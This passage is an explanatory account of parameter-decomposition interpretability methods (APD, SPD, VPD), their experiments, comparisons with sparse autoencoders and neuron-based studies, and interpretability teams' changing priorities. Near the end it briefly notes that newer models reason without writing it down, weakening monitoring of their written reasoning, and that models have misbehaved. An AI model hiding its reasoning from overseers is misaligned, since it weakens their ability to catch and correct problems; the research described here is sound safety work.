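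They then trained a network to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. For each input x<sub>i</sub>, the correct output was x<sub>i</sub> + ReLU(x<sub>i</sub>), and only a few inputs were active at a time. A simple solution would use one neuron for each of 50 functions and leave out the other 50. The trained network did better on average by spreading each function over several neurons, but its outputs were only approximate: for one input set to 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2.

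APD found components that each computed one of the 100 functions, using largely the same neurons as the original network. To test them, the researchers repeatedly removed a random half of the components. The output changed little if they kept the component for the active input and a great deal if they removed it. Some components also computed part of a second function. APD gave similar but messier results when the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers.

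This model's relevance to larger networks is less clear. Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish whether it depended on few inputs being active, as superposition does. Heimersheim, Jai Bhagat and others later described it in the title of a post as "(probably) not computation in superposition". If they are right, APD's success with the 100 functions is weak evidence that it could separate superposed computations in a language model.

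Filan had a different worry, that the toy models tested APD's ability to find representations of individual inputs more than its ability to find steps in a computation. Sharkey agreed and proposed putting a rotation matrix or an identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged) in the middle of the superposition model. APD should find this matrix as one separate mechanism used on every input.

### Cost and sensitivity

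Each APD component is as large as the network itself. For a language model the size of Conjecture's (31 million parameters), 1,000 components would contain 31 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues put the worst case at the order of N² and described APD as suitable only for toy models. They argued that training SAEs on every layer and working out the connections between them might take even more resources, but they gave no measurements.

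APD was also very sensitive to its settings, especially k. In the model with 100 functions, about one input was active at a time on average. Setting k to 1 made some components take on two functions, while setting it to 1.28 spread some functions over several components. Sharkey told Filan that the team looked for values of k that recovered the known mechanisms. Nobody could do that for a network whose mechanisms are unknown, so these experiments showed that APD could represent the correct decomposition, but not that it would find it without that knowledge.

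### Stochastic parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented SPD, a method that is more stable and needs less compute. By the time the paper appeared in June 2025, all three had moved from Apollo to Goodfire, but Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it at Apollo. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* also credits Apollo with much of the groundwork.

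SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a 1,000-by-50 matrix, a full-rank component contains 50,000 numbers, while a subcomponent needs only 1,050, in one list of 1,000 and one of 50. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, which allows for superposition. Researchers must then group subcomponents that are active together into full parameter components, which they could do by eye in the toy models.

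SPD replaces attributions and the choice of k with a learned causal importance, g, for each subcomponent on each input. When g is 0, removing the subcomponent completely doesn't change the output, and when g is 1, removing any of it does. A very small network predicts g from how strongly the input activates the subcomponent.

Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

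$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ drawn evenly from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

The mask therefore lies between g and 1. If g is 0.2 and the random draw r is 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the subcomponent keeps 60% of its strength.

In the colour model, a correct prediction for pure red is g = 1 for the red column and g = 0 for the other two. If the draws are 0.5 for green and 0.9 for blue, the masks are 1, 0.5 and 0.9. The network then calculates 1, −0.25 and −0.45, and the ReLU turns these into pure red, as before. But if the prediction for red were 0.2 and its mask were 0.6, the network would return 0.36, because it uses the red column twice. Training would then raise g.

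The full loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{all}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

The first term compares the sum of the subcomponents with the original weights. The second measures the change in the output when random masks apply to all the layers at once, and the third does the same for one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises high importance, because otherwise SPD could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

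Random masks bring training much closer to the strict definition of inactivity, since any combination of partial removals may come up. In the comments on *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the post announcing APD, a reader worried that learned masks might find mechanisms that the model doesn't use. The team replied that the strict definition should prevent this. But SPD only samples the possible combinations, so it can miss a rare one that changes the output.

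### What SPD recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the superposition experiments and added versions with an identity matrix in the middle, much as Sharkey had proposed. APD failed on these versions. For each method, the table shows how closely the recovered columns match the true ones in direction, then their average length relative to the true length. Both values would be 1 for a perfect result.

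| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998; 0.893 | 1.000; 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996; 0.935 | 1.000; 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000; 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000; 1.031 |

SPD removed nearly all the shrinkage, partly because it penalises importance rather than the size of the weights. It also decomposed the identity matrices into 2 and 10 subcomponents, the fewest possible. In the smaller model, 20 subcomponents were available, and SPD left the surplus close to zero. This is direct evidence that the method can resist splitting, though only for a very simple matrix.

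SPD also handled a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, whereas APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. The results for the two- and three-layer networks still varied with the random starting point.

In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD's result partly contradicted APD's. Both methods found one piece per function in the matrix leading into the neurons. APD also split the output matrix, which leads out of the neurons, into about 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were active together, in effect a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD's result came from a poor choice of k. They admit that they didn't know which answer to expect, so the toy model did not provide an independent check for the output matrix.

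Setting β<sub>3</sub> too high can bring splitting back. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this, the outgoing matrix broke into roughly one subcomponent per function. The error in the network's output also rose, so a researcher would be able to tell that something was wrong. SPD is therefore less arbitrary than a method that can always add latents without losing accuracy, but it still needs tuning.

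Compute also remained an obstacle. In 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* still described the amount needed for large models as vast. The SPD paper tested only toy models, and the team first decomposed a full language model with its third method, VPD.

### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Filan's first reaction to APD was that it sounded like a sparse autoencoder for the network. Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He rewrote part of Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition as a case for "Activation Decomposition", roughly what the field was already doing, and asked why decomposing parameters should be so different.

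Sharkey accepted much of the comparison. He told Filan that both methods try to describe a network with as few objects as possible, but that APD works on the computations and SAEs on their results. He reminded Shai that he hadn't called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. He had designed it to solve the problems with SAEs, so he expected the two to be similar, but he thought it would make ideas such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

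The requirement that the components sum to the weights is a more concrete difference, and the identity-matrix experiment shows that it matters. But both approaches still rely on sparsity to choose among possible descriptions. Sharkey had argued that no mechanism can be missing if the components sum to the network. That is true of the weights, but another commenter pointed out that a decomposition could leave one large component that nobody can explain. Such a component would leave much the same gap in understanding as an SAE's reconstruction error.

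### Mechanisms that share a parameter

The commenter also objected to requiring that the components sum to the original weights. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms both need a certain weight at its full value of 3. If each component contains the full 3, the sum is 6, which is unfaithful to the original network. If each contains 1.5, removing one damages the other. The commenter suggested that with enough such overlaps, the method would merge everything back into the original network.

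If two mechanisms share a single weight, that weight can become a third component that is active whenever either mechanism is. But each mechanism then consists of two components, and with many overlaps the network would break into fragments with no clear role of their own.

Braun and colleagues had already given the name "parameter linearity" to the assumption that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. It held approximately in their toy models, and current theories of how networks compute in superposition also satisfy it. They considered it an empirical question whether the assumption holds for larger networks. Sharkey also accepted that some networks may not be decomposable at all. He told Filan that a network trained on modular arithmetic might use all its mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would return the original network.

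## The 2026 language model test and the rival case for neurons

Toy networks could not show whether a language model's mechanisms add up to its weights. Christensen took a first step in 2025 by applying SPD to a small transformer trained on induction, the task of finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting whatever followed it. SPD identified the attention heads responsible. In the same work, Christensen also applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a language model's layers all at once, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Sharkey managed the project, and the web version came out on 5 May 2026.

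They called the method adversarial parameter decomposition. They had already used the initials APD for their first method, so they abbreviated this one to VPD, taking the V from "adversarial".

### What VPD adds to SPD

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and random masks. It also searches, within the limits set by the importances, for the masks that change the model's output most, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that increases the change fastest. The decomposition is then trained to keep the output the same even under those masks.

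An invented example shows why random masks may miss a problem. Suppose 100 pairs of subcomponents are marked unimportant, and in each pair one adds 0.1 to an output while the other subtracts 0.1. Removing all of them leaves the output unchanged. Random masks leave each pair slightly unbalanced, but the errors mostly cancel, so the output typically changes by only about 0.4. An adversary that keeps every positive member and removes every negative one changes the output by 10.

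The other main addition is a penalty on how often the model uses a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed strongly along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way. Limiting each piece to rank one doesn't prevent this, because two rank-one matrices that write to the same direction add up to another rank-one matrix. The original penalty doesn't prevent it either, since it charges the same for one subcomponent used 1,000 times as for two used 500 times each. The new penalty is

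$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |g_{c,n}|^p \,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{n'=1}^{N}|g_{c,n'}|^p\Big)$$

where g<sub>c,n</sub> is the importance of subcomponent c at position n, and N is the number of positions in a batch of text. Before the division by N, a subcomponent with importance 1 at 1,000 positions costs 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 1,001, or about 9,970. Two that share the same positions equally cost about 8,970 together. This rewards separating unrelated jobs, but it also rewards splitting in general, so the masks have to stop the process from going too far.

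### The test model

The researchers trained their own four-layer transformer on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model has 67 million parameters, about twice as many as the language model in the Conjecture report. They decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. They left out the matrices that turn words into vectors and vectors back into word predictions.

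VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each position in the text. To see how much of the model's ability these captured, Bushnaq and colleagues measured its loss, the error in its predictions of the next word, with different subcomponents switched on. They also converted each loss into the share of pretraining compute the model had used by the point in its original training run when it predicted equally well.

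| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The comparable figure for OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4 was 10% when replacing a single layer. VPD recovered 8% to 27% while replacing the weights in every layer. That favours VPD, although the comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size and training. The 82.4% would pass the 75% threshold in Greenblatt's bet about SAEs, but it requires all the subcomponents at once, so it isn't a short explanation.

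The table also bears on the earlier objection that a large unexplained piece might remain. In each matrix, VPD puts whatever the subcomponents fail to cover into a remainder, which can have any rank. Training treats this remainder as unimportant on every input and penalises its size. All the results in the table leave it out, and with every subcomponent at full strength the loss rises by only 0.01, so little of the model's ability is in the remainder. Removing the subcomponents that VPD has marked as unimportant raises the loss by another 0.22. The unexplained part is therefore mostly spread over many small contributions that a short description leaves out.

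### The splitting test

Feature splitting was one of Sharkey's main complaints about SAEs. Masks should prevent it because they switch on subcomponents that must stay off for a split description to work.

A layer that copies the circle of weekdays described earlier needs only two subcomponents, one for each axis. A split version could have seven, each copying one day's direction, with only Monday's marked as important on Mondays. Monday's subcomponent alone gives the right output and is penalized less than using two. But the seven add up to 3.5 times the original matrix, so something else in the decomposition has to subtract 2.5 times that matrix. If the masks keep all seven and remove the part that subtracts, the output is 3.5 times as long as it should be. Random masks vary between such extremes, and an adversary can find the extremes directly.

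The same reasoning rules out a description with a separate part for every input, which Jenner had raised as an objection to *Sparsify*. Each part could reproduce the right output on its own input, but the other parts would interfere as soon as the masks switched them on.

To test this, the researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. They counted those that were active at least once per million words or word fragments. This threshold differs from the one used for the figure of 10,000. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every capacity, and accuracy and sparsity stayed roughly constant. Transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all their latents. The team saw the same pattern in its toy models and in a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

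This is the best evidence so far for Sharkey's claim that parameter decomposition avoids a fault of SAEs, which is that the number of latents largely depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The number of components VPD finds does not depend on its capacity, though the weight given to each penalty may still affect that number, as it did with SPD.

### Attention across several heads

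Attention was another of Sharkey's reasons for leaving SAEs. An attention head determines how much each earlier position contributes by comparing the current position's query with that earlier position's key. Researchers have usually studied one head at a time, but a subcomponent of the query or key weights can span all the heads in a layer.

In the second layer of the test model, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous position. Researchers would normally call this a previous-token head and attribute the behaviour to it. VPD instead found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that interact strongly at short distances in several heads. The query subcomponent was important at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them, whereas removing any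 other query subcomponent had almost no effect on this.

The information each head copied from the recent words seemed largely different, although the evidence was weak. The behaviour may be spread out because several heads can carry more information than one. A description that covered only the most obvious head would miss what the others contribute.

### Editing the model by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the computation, changing one should have a predictable effect. The team chose a subcomponent in the third layer that was active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would predict the letter "o" next, producing ":o".

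The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank additions to a model's weights, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding words less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the text more. One trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues said they had picked an unusually favourable case, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that researchers can use a subcomponent to change a model without retraining it, but it doesn't yet give a practical reason to prefer VPD when training examples are available.

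### Where the decomposition fails

An adversary can find VPD masks that greatly change the model's predictions, even though the masks were supposed to be harmless however they were chosen. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. The researchers measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. At the higher values, the altered model gives almost no probability to words that the original predicts.

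This limits what researchers can do with explanations of single inputs. They would like to combine the set of subcomponents that explains one input with the set that explains another, to explain both inputs. This works only if the extra subcomponents don't disturb either output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to adversarial masks that requires.

They also argue that complete resistance may be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, unused circuits add a little interference, and a strong enough adversary can make many small errors add up, as in the example with 100 pairs. Those combinations may rarely arise when someone studies or edits a model. This is reasonable, but it weakens the strict definition of inactivity that was meant to distinguish real mechanisms from convenient descriptions, and researchers now have to decide how much failure to accept.

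VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better than standard transcoders under three ways of counting active parts, but the two methods had different training objectives. VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train to reproduce the activations at each layer. When the team matched the objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared, though it still held up better than the transcoders on objectives other than the one used in training.

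To test whether people could understand the subcomponents, the researchers had a language model try to pick out the one passage in a group that did not activate a given subcomponent. VPD's scores were competitive with those of standard transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. Sharkey's case for VPD's subcomponents therefore rests less on interpretability than on splitting, attention and their direct relation to the weights.

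Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped subcomponents into full parameter components, because the subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret on their own. The test therefore provides little evidence about the larger mechanisms the theory describes. Their diagrams of particular behaviours show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them, and no one could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't yet explained the network's computation.

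### Sharkey's forecast

In 2025 Sharkey estimated that a scalable method would take between three months and three years. VPD appeared about fifteen months after APD and extended the approach from toy networks to a small language model. If that was what he meant by scalable, his forecast was right.

But at 67 million parameters, the model is about half the size of GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. The team lists larger models as future work and expects to need better adversarial searches, better predictions of importance and more efficient code. It also suggests decomposing only the parts of a model that matter for a chosen set of inputs. A demonstration on a model people use would be much better evidence that the method scales, and the range of dates Sharkey gave extends to 2028.

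### The case for ordinary neurons

While Sharkey's team was working on VPD, other researchers were questioning whether networks need to be taken apart at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and they used the neurons to trace how a model arrives at its outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues briefly acknowledged this line of work in their VPD paper.

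The broadest challenge came from Sharkey's own company in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for most polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped establish the older view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard example of superposition. He now says no later part of the network reads the car feature back out of that combination of neurons.

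In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were what made neurons hard to interpret, each neuron in these networks should have represented more unrelated things.

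Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90% of these had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs arise because a neuron gradually extends its range. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata described the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job.

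In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reported more systematic tests. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or word fragment to a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what made each neuron activate and how later parts of the model used its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

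AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. Random text makes this fairly easy, so another test is more informative. The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

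*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. Jasmine Shone did the work as an Anthropic fellow. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.

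In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found for SAEs. The neurons did better than keyword searches, though, and steered models about as well as trained methods, without needing any training of their own.

### What the neuron results put in doubt

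SAEs and parameter decomposition both assume that a network's own units are too tangled to study directly, so researchers must train something else to find better ones. In Sharkey's history of the field, polysemantic neurons were the problem that ended the first wave of research. If most neurons are readable, there is much less reason to use either method, at least in MLPs.

VPD's results provide some support for this view. Linda Linsefors, a VPD coauthor, noted in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons. The test model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and VPD used only about 10,000 subcomponents even with attention included. This low count is evidence against a large number of hidden mechanisms in the MLPs, but it doesn't mean that each subcomponent corresponds to one neuron. Linsefors still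 expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also at Anthropic, still start from the older premise that neurons are polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they argue that even with perfect features, the weights can appear to connect features that never interact in practice, because features share a limited number of dimensions. This is a problem for anyone trying to read a network's computation from its parameters, whichever units they use.

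The number of neurons may be a greater obstacle than their meanings. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed at each position rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active MLP block out of their calculation. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

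A list of 286,000 readable neurons is a long explanation. VPD's 205 subcomponents per position look far shorter, though they came from a much smaller model and raised its loss by about 8%. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model with the same permitted loss. The neuron studies also don't offer an alternative to VPD's account of attention, since attention has no MLP neurons. But they do make it harder to justify decomposing an MLP without first checking what its neurons already explain.

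### Anthropic's change of priorities

The goal of explaining models completely also lost some institutional support. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by decomposing them. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

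Lindsey gave urgent reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems, and Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved. The team had also found it difficult to produce a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate internal activity into text were already proving useful.

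These are reasons to put other work first. They don't show that parameter decomposition is mistaken, but it may be years before researchers can use it on large models, and they can already use competing tools on those models.
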